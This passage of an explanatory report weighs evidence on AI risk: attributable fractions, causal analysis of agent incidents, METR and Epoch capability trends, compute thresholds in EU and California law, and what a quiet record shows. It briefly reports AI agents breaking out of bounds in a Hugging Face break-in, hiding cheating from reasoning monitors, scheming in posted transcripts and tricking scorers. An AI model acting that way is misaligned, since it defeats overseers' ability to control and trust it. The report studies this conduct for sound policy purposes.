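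The NCSC judged that the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But it said that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond that of a typical attacker, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The attacks might still not have happened without AI. The NCSC warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Because AI can search quickly and with little human effort, it can lead to break-ins that no human would have bothered to attempt. Murray and colleagues' equation for expected harm includes the number of attempts, which AI may increase even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Good security could have prevented the attacks, but AI may still have been necessary for them, because a break-in can require both AI and poor security.

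AI-assisted attacks can increase without any increase in the total number of attacks if attackers simply switch tools. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen one by 3 November. The NCSC's later statement is good evidence that attackers used AI and that it made them more efficient, but weaker evidence of how many attacks would not have happened without it.

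Its judgement that the attacks were not new may also soon be out of date. In early December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The attributable fraction

Nobody can replay a cyberattack or a laboratory success without AI, but a comparison of groups can show how often AI made the difference. Epidemiologists use a measure called the attributable fraction for this purpose, for example to estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. If RR is the risk ratio, then:

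attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If 100 out of 1,000 people succeed at a task without AI, and the risk ratio is 1.42, the pooled estimate from the Cambridge laboratory trial, then 142 people in a similar group of 1,000 would succeed with AI. The 42 additional successes are about 30 percent of the 142, so there is about a 30 percent chance that a person picked at random from those 142 would have failed without AI.

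| Risk ratio | Origin of the ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Cell culture in the Cambridge trial | 20% |
| 1.42 | Typical task in the Cambridge trial, pooled estimate | 30% |
| 2 | A doubling of the success rate | 50% |
| 3.4 | Accuracy of novices on biology problems at a computer | 71% |

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50 percent. The attributable fraction exceeds 50 percent only when the risk ratio is above 2. The doubling-of-risk rule comes from this, and it treats AI as probably the cause in a typical case only if AI more than doubles the risk.

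The pooled estimate is below that line, but it is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, the attributable fraction is negative, which would mean that AI prevented more successes than it caused, and at the high end it is 62 percent. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published results well, the true ratio has about a one in seven chance of being above 2.

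The formula also needs a risk ratio. The probable odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues published would give 76 percent instead of 71.

#### What the formula assumes

Attributing a harm to AI requires that AI caused the difference in outcomes between people who used it and people who did not. Random assignment makes this a reasonable assumption in a trial. In incident data, people who use AI may be more determined or more skilled than those who do not, and might have succeeded more often even without it.

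The ratio must also have external validity for the person and the model in question.

The formula also assumes that AI never turns a success into a failure. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices would succeed without AI and 14 succeed with it. The formula attributes 4 of the 14 successes to AI, or 29 percent. But AI models sometimes gave participants in the Cambridge trial wrong DNA sequences. If bad advice made 3 of the original 10 fail, only 7 of the 14 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 7, or 50 percent, needed AI. A trial would have the same result in both cases, so the result can't show which one occurred. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and AI may still have been the probable cause when the ratio is below 2.

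#### Why its use for individuals is disputed

US courts have disagreed about the doubling rule in cases about drugs and toxic substances. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, a federal appeals court required evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In *Landrigan v. Celotex*, a 1992 case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court treated a risk ratio of 2 as one piece of evidence among others. It allowed experts to use facts about the individual to argue that asbestos was the cause even at a lower ratio.

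The New Jersey approach makes more sense for AI because investigators may have a record of what the system did. If a saved conversation shows that a novice failed repeatedly until a chatbot identified the mistake, the chance that AI was necessary is well above the average for the group. That chance is well below average if the novice had already found the same answer in a video.

A strict cut-off also treats similar cases very differently. At a ratio of 1.9, every claim would fail even though AI caused 47 percent of the harms, but at 2.1 every claim would succeed, including those for the 48 percent of harms that AI did not cause.

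The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the formula counts only extra cases, so it can miss cases in which an exposure made the harm happen sooner. Suppose that each group in a trial has 20 novices, who would each need ten weeks to complete a task without AI and six weeks with it. If the trial ended after 12 weeks, it would record 20 successes in each group, a ratio of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero. If it ended after eight weeks, it would record 20 successes with AI and none without, an attributable fraction of 1, even though the effect of AI was the same.

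This may matter in practice, since the AI group in Cambridge succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Whether AI caused a harm that it only made happen sooner is partly a legal question, so calculating a ratio cannot settle it.

### Causal analysis of agent incidents

Investigators in aviation and other safety-critical fields look for a chain of causes behind each accident, from management decisions to an individual's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach and divides the possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it received. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

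Their framework was published before the Hugging Face break-in, but it fits the case well.

| Kind of cause | Possible examples at Hugging Face | Records that help to test them |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Some agents had trained while they could exchange messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended | Training records, and access to the model |
| Contextual factors | Impossible tasks, a shared package store, exposed credentials | Task instructions, tool permissions, server logs |
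| Cognitive errors | A false belief about the scorer, and decisions to continue despite knowing that the attack was out of bounds | Transcripts of actions and written reasoning |

Ezell and colleagues group the records an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases rarely have any of these. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* adds records of the organisation's decisions, such as changes to safeguards and who approved them. Without records of those decisions, an investigator could explain the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face but not why OpenAI let the tests continue after the warning in June.

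An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but it is not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the cheating. Investigators therefore need to check the reasoning against what the agent did.

Access to the model matters because researchers can put a copy of an AI agent back in the same situation and change one condition, which they cannot do with a human suspect. They could test whether an impossible task was necessary for a breakout attempt by giving impossible tasks to many copies and possible tasks to a control group, then comparing how often each group tried to break out. Researchers could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed off access even to its own researchers. A rule about keeping evidence would therefore need to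 cover the model as well as the logs, although keeping a dangerous model is itself risky.

When human attackers use AI, the evidence is more scattered. The victim may have network logs, and the attacker has the instructions. The AI company has the conversation only if the model ran on its computers, so no company has a record if the attacker downloaded an open model. Keeping more conversations would help investigators but put users' privacy at risk.

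Researchers who cannot see company logs can sometimes use conversations that people post online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that users or developers did not intend. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. Greater public interest therefore probably does not explain the whole increase, but growing use of agents might. A posted transcript can show what an agent did and sometimes what the user had asked for, but not how the developer trained the agent.

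## What do capability and compute trends show, and how far ahead can they see?

Trials and incident records describe AI systems that people have already used. A trend series can also support a forecast, if its growth rate continues. Three kinds of series come up often in debates about regulation: METR's time horizon, combined indices of test scores, and estimates of the computation used to train models.

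### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

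An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h were 16 hours and k were 1, the agent would have a 50 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task, an 80 percent chance with a four-hour task and a 20 percent chance with a 64-hour task. Its 80 percent time horizon would be four hours.

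The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times shorter. The agent's chance of success is not 50% on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

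*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster in recent years. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95 percent interval from 107 to 161 days.

The newest figures come from November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series for METR with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates rather than measurements.

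The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tracks similar trends for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It also found that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The doubling rate is slower than METR's but does not contradict it, because the institute's figures are a year old and come from different tasks.

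### Putting different tests on one scale

Models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI compares the index to chess ratings. Each model has one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, D. A third number, a, describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Using another logistic curve, the expected score is:

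score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose that a is 1 for two benchmarks, and that model A scores 88 percent on the easier one and 50 percent on the harder one. The formula then places the harder benchmark two units above the easier one in difficulty. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 88 percent, so its capability is two units above A's. B should score about 98 percent on the easier benchmark. Overlaps like this let researchers compare a new model with an old one even if the two never took the same benchmark.

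Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the highest score on its capability scale has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. At 14 points a year, an improvement as large as the one between those two models takes about 17 months. The points are not percentages, so a model with 165 points is not 10 percent more capable than one with 150.

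A single overall score also does not show differences between subjects. A model could gain several points by improving at mathematics while its knowledge of virology stayed the same. An official concerned about biological weapons needs to see the biology scores separately.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, demonstrates how researchers can use an index to look for a change in the pace of progress. METR tried this with Anthropic's scores on an index called AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate of the overall pace of progress as roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of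 the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence.

Outsiders have few ways to check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### Estimating training computation

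Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so researchers usually estimate it from the hardware and the training time:

training computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

If a company trains a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed, training takes about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders seldom know the percentage achieved. At 30 percent, the total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50 percent, 3.9 × 10^26. When a company has published the size of its model and its training data, researchers can also check the estimate from those figures, because training most language models takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the data.

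Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If fivefold growth had continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be several times bigger, so either growth has slowed or companies have not disclosed enough for anyone to estimate the newest runs.

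There are physical and economic reasons to expect training compute to grow more slowly. Part of the increase has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI says their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), though developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

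The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. Once the top developers have most of the chips, their growth will depend more on total production.

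### Extending the lines

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m ÷ d) in m months. Over 24 months, that factor is 64 (six doublings) if the doubling time is four months, but only about 11 if it is seven months. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, and treats a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Origin of the rate | Growth in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach a working year |
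|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 102 times | 4,100 hours | 20 months |
| 4 months | Round figure | 64 times | 2,600 hours | 23 months |
| 5.3 months | Slow end of METR's January 2026 interval | 23 times | 930 hours | 30 months |
| 7 months | Original estimate, since 2019 | 11 times | 430 hours | 40 months |

Counting from November 2026, the trend reaches a working year in July 2028 at the rate in the first row and in March 2030 at the rate in the last. METR has published both rates for the same kind of measurement, so a law that depended on the date would have to allow for a 20-month gap.

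An error in the starting point matters less over this period. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also have distorted the doubling time.

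Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This objection is weaker for the latest trend, because horizons have kept doubling quickly in the range where Fithian found a nearly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

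Recent results also fit the faster rates better. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. A seven-month doubling time would give about 17 hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time about 43. The reported horizon of a working week is much closer to 43 hours, although METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she already considered her forecast much too low.

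These results suggest that the recent rate is a reasonable basis for planning about a year ahead. Beyond two years, the plausible rates lead to such different dates that a regulator would do better to plan for a range and revise it with each new measurement. Even that range assumes that growth stays exponential. Growth could be faster than projected if AI speeds up AI research, or slower if the supply of chips becomes a constraint.

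### What breaks a series

A series becomes unreliable when models can do most of the tasks in the test. METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra notes that the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the top of that interval is more than 14 months of progress ahead of the bottom.

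When few tasks remain, small choices have large effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier version fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of the 14 were hacking exercises and machine-learning problems, which companies train their models to do for commercial reasons, so a rising score may partly reflect practice on those types of task.

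New tasks solve the first problem but make results harder to compare over time. In January, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the test. When an organisation changes its test, it should run many old models on the new version so readers can separate the effect of the change from real progress. METR reran only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

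Reasoning models often do better when they use more computation to answer a question, so a developer can raise a model's score without training a new one, and estimates of training computation leave out this gain. Benchmark scores include it, but a score that costs hundreds of dollars per question is weak evidence of what someone with a small budget could do. Researchers can keep a series comparable by testing every model with the same budget or publishing the cost beside each score.

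Most public series also leave out models that companies have not released. METR's page covers only public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. The page has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a result. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an internal model, so a regulator following only public measurements would have had no data on the system that did most of the damage. A smooth trend also gives no warning of a single model well ahead of it, as Claude Mythos Preview was in hacking.

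### Tests and real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, but most jobs are less clearly defined and harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. On these judgement tasks, the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to calculate a reliable growth rate.

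In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's series and Epoch's index. In the internal data, the real tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

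The comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon does not show how long a job an employer can hand over, but weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. An employee's request may leave out background that METR's instructions include, and some of the requests may be impossible. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. The benchmark's usefulness to regulators depends largely on whether the dangerous activity resembles the test. A hacker can check at once whether an attack on a program works, but someone growing a virus may wait days to discover a mistake.

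### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used training computation rather than the two measures of capability to decide which developers a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

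If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the tenfold difference between the EU and California compute thresholds represents only about 17 months of growth. Grok 4's training took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's.

Computation is convenient for setting a legal threshold because a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check it against records of chips and training time. Small errors in the calculation matter only near the threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, even the lowest estimate was above both thresholds. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes longer and costs more, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to elicit them.

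The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. It leaves out the model's training data, its safeguards and the computation used to run it. A specialised model trained on biological data may need far less computation than a general chatbot and still be more useful for designing a pathogen. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less training. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two years later, and a model with that ability could fall below California's threshold. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against these thresholds more broadly, on the grounds that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly.

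Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds in another paper that year, accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and should not choose safety measures based on it alone. The EU's law partly follows this approach. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

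This defence is persuasive when crossing the threshold leads to modest duties, such as notifying an authority and testing the model, because the developer of a harmless model loses only some time and money. It is weaker for an expensive duty or a ban on release, which would place a heavy burden on that developer solely because the model crossed the threshold. The defence also does little to address dangerous models below the threshold, since a regulator has to learn about them in some other way before it can designate them. A fixed threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, but more efficient training will also let capable models stay under it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and a California state agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

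### Capability and the probability of harm

Even a perfect measure of capability would not give a regulator the probability of an attack. Better models can affect every term in Murray and colleagues' equation for expected harm, from the number of attackers to the damage, but the trend series measure none of these terms directly. The Cambridge trial used models from a generation that had beaten virologists on written tests, yet they gave novices little measurable help completing the core laboratory tasks.

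The chance of success need not grow at the same rate as the time horizon either. Suppose an attack requires a task that takes a skilled person 20 hours, and METR's curve applies with k = 1. Each row of the table has a horizon four times as long as the row above, an increase that takes eight months if the horizon doubles every four months.

| Time horizon | Chance of completing the 20-hour task |
|---|---|
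| 1.25 hours | 6% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 80% |
| 320 hours | 94% |

The first fourfold increase in the horizon more than triples the chance of success, while the last raises it by less than a fifth. A regulator who assumed that risk doubles with the horizon would overestimate each increase. But an attack that requires several such tasks can become feasible quite suddenly. If it requires five tasks, each with an independent chance of success, the chance of completing them all rises from about 3 percent with a 20-hour horizon to 33 percent with an 80-hour one.

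These percentages also apply only when nobody is trying to stop the attacker. METR's tasks have no security team to notice and shut down an intrusion, and a real target may use the same models to find and repair its weaknesses first. The number of people who want to attack could stay at zero for years while the time horizon doubles several times, or it could rise quickly when a capable model becomes free to download.

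## Does the absence of a catastrophe show that the risk is low?

Many people who oppose strict rules for AI argue that if chatbots made mass killing much easier, someone would have used them for it by now. Hundreds of millions of people have used capable chatbots for more than three years, and terrorists have had much the same access as everyone else. Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack, or any other catastrophe, to a chatbot.

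Would-be attackers seem to have had the chance to get help from AI models. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The German broadcaster DW described a test in which the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. About 32 percent produced usable information.

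This argument can be made only about catastrophes, because smaller attacks involving AI have occurred. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor described earlier, links deaths to groups that used chatbots for bomb-making and planning. The entry was generated by software and does not establish that the attacks would have failed without AI.

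### The sceptical reading of the biology evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early and careful statement of the sceptical case. Its 13 authors, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, reviewed public research on whether chatbots would help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological models would help them design toxins or pathogens.

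Peppin and colleagues found four studies of chatbots. One, with small groups of students who had no scientific training, concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no control group. The RAND and OpenAI trials from 2024 found no significant uplift compared with using the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail for anyone to judge the claim. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which someone had misused a biological AI model to cause real harm. They also stressed how much an attacker needs besides information, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and materials.

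The paper concludes that biological harm from AI is a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. It bases this mainly on the weakness of the evidence for uplift, and much less on the absence of attacks. Quoting the paper as proof that AI is safe overstates its conclusion.

The Cambridge laboratory trial supported the review's emphasis on practical skill, at least for the models of mid-2025. The review's finding about information is out of date, because the later trials of novices at a computer and of biologists using Claude Mythos Preview both found significant uplift. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the review, was later the first-named author on the California report, which argued that policymakers should consider sound predictions as well as observed harm.

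### What a quiet period can rule out

Suppose that catastrophes occur at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To find a 95 percent upper bound, statisticians look for the rate at which such a long quiet period would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = 3 ÷ T

If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate and none happens in n years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above one a year at that confidence level, and few people who worry about AI expect catastrophes that often.

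| Quiet period | Highest rate it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 a year |
| 3 years | 1 a year |
| 30 years | 1 in 10 years |
| 300 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 1,000 years | 3 in 1,000 years |

The last row corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the forecasting panel's first median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. With no other evidence, it would take about 1,000 years without such an outbreak to rule out a higher yearly risk.

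The top row may be the most relevant today, because the period without a catastrophe should be counted from when the dangerous capability appeared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it cannot give the same assurance for its current models. It judged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Counted from June 2026, the period without a catastrophe is six months, which is consistent with a rate of up to six catastrophes a year.

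The count could also reasonably start earlier. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered that rating in the autumn. Counting from August 2025 gives about 16 months without a catastrophe and an upper bound of a little over two catastrophes a year.

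Other evidence makes a rate as high as six catastrophes a year very unlikely, but the quiet period by itself does not.

### Updating an earlier estimate

The upper bound does not show how likely each rate below it is. To judge that, an official has to start with an estimate made before looking at the record, then update it using Bayes's theorem.

Suppose an official thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The probability of three quiet years is 0.9³, or 0.729, if the higher figure is right, and 0.999³, or 0.997, if the lower one is. The updated probability of the higher figure is:

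(0.5 × 0.729) ÷ (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.997) = 0.42

After three years without a catastrophe, the official's probability that the higher risk is the correct one has fallen only from 50 to 42 percent. The right-hand column below gives the average of the two risks, weighted by their updated probabilities.

| Quiet period | Probability that the yearly risk is 10% | Average risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
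| None yet | 50% | 5.1% |
| 6 months | 49% | 4.9% |
| 3 years | 42% | 4.3% |
| 10 years | 26% | 2.7% |
| 30 years | 4% | 0.5% |

The starting estimate matters much more than the three years without a catastrophe. A second official who gave the higher figure only one chance in 11 would end at about 7 percent. The two officials would still disagree by nearly as much as before, so those three years are unlikely to settle their argument.

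The absence of a catastrophe does count heavily against predictions of very high risk. If the official had been choosing between annual risks of 0.1 percent and 90 percent, three years without a catastrophe would have cut the probability of the higher figure from one half to about one in 1,000. Anyone who thought in 2023 that chatbots would almost certainly lead to a biological catastrophe within a year or two should have changed their mind.

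Three years without a catastrophe are nearly useless as evidence of whether AI has doubled a small risk. The probability of three such years is 99.7 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 99.4 percent if it is 0.2 percent.

### Disasters that would leave no observers

Some philosophers have argued that a record without catastrophes is even weaker evidence of low risk than this, because nobody would be left to record the worst disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) claimed that estimates from past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that destroy their observers. In one of their examples, a huge volcanic eruption occurs in half of all periods, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would typically find that eruptions had occurred in only one period in 11, so the true rate would be 5.5 times the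 one they observed.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that humanity's long survival is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare, since humanity would probably not have lasted this long if they were common. He argues that this evidence cancels out the bias from seeing only a history that humans survived. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history but whose existence does not depend on it. She and a human would have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

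Thomas has the stronger argument, but a regulator seldom needs to settle the dispute, because it concerns only disasters that would leave no observers, such as human extinction. An attack that killed a million people would leave billions alive to record it.

### When silence is informative

An airline regulator can learn a lot from an absence of crashes. If one type of aircraft flies 30 million hours without a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is one per ten million hours. This record is informative because the aircraft has had many opportunities to crash, nobody would overlook a crash, and next year's flights will be much like last year's. AI-assisted attacks differ in several ways.

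The number of attempts is unknown. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 3 ÷ n. If 300 groups had seriously tried to make a biological weapon with a capable model and all had failed, the chance of success would probably be below 1 percent. If only three had tried, it could still be as high as 63 percent. (The simple formula does not work for such small numbers, so this is the exact figure.)

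The Decoder reports that hundreds of people have asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides. But asking doesn't show that someone tried to make a weapon or poison, and some of these people may have been curious or testing the system.

Interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram give some support to the sceptics. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes this research by Antonia Jülich of the University of Cambridge. The blogger dexteringram reports in *The handler was the app* that it included 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. The former members described strong enthusiasm for AI, but the group used it for conventional fighting. In one case, fighters used it to learn how to jump trenches on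 motorcycles, and 18 of them died in training. A violent group with access to chatbots may prefer familiar weapons. However, some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, so its preference could change if such weapons became easier to make.

A catastrophe would be easy to detect, but the events leading up to it are often missed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends treating a category of harm with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". This is sound advice for hidden harms such as biased decisions, which may not get through the six filters between an event and a database. It is too cautious for an attack that kills 100,000 people, because everyone would notice the deaths. Investigators could still fail to recognise that the attack was deliberate or that AI was involved. Anthropic notes that a deliberate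 release of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. If there were only a 50 percent chance of tracing a catastrophe to AI, the upper bound on the rate after three years without a known case would double, from one a year to two.

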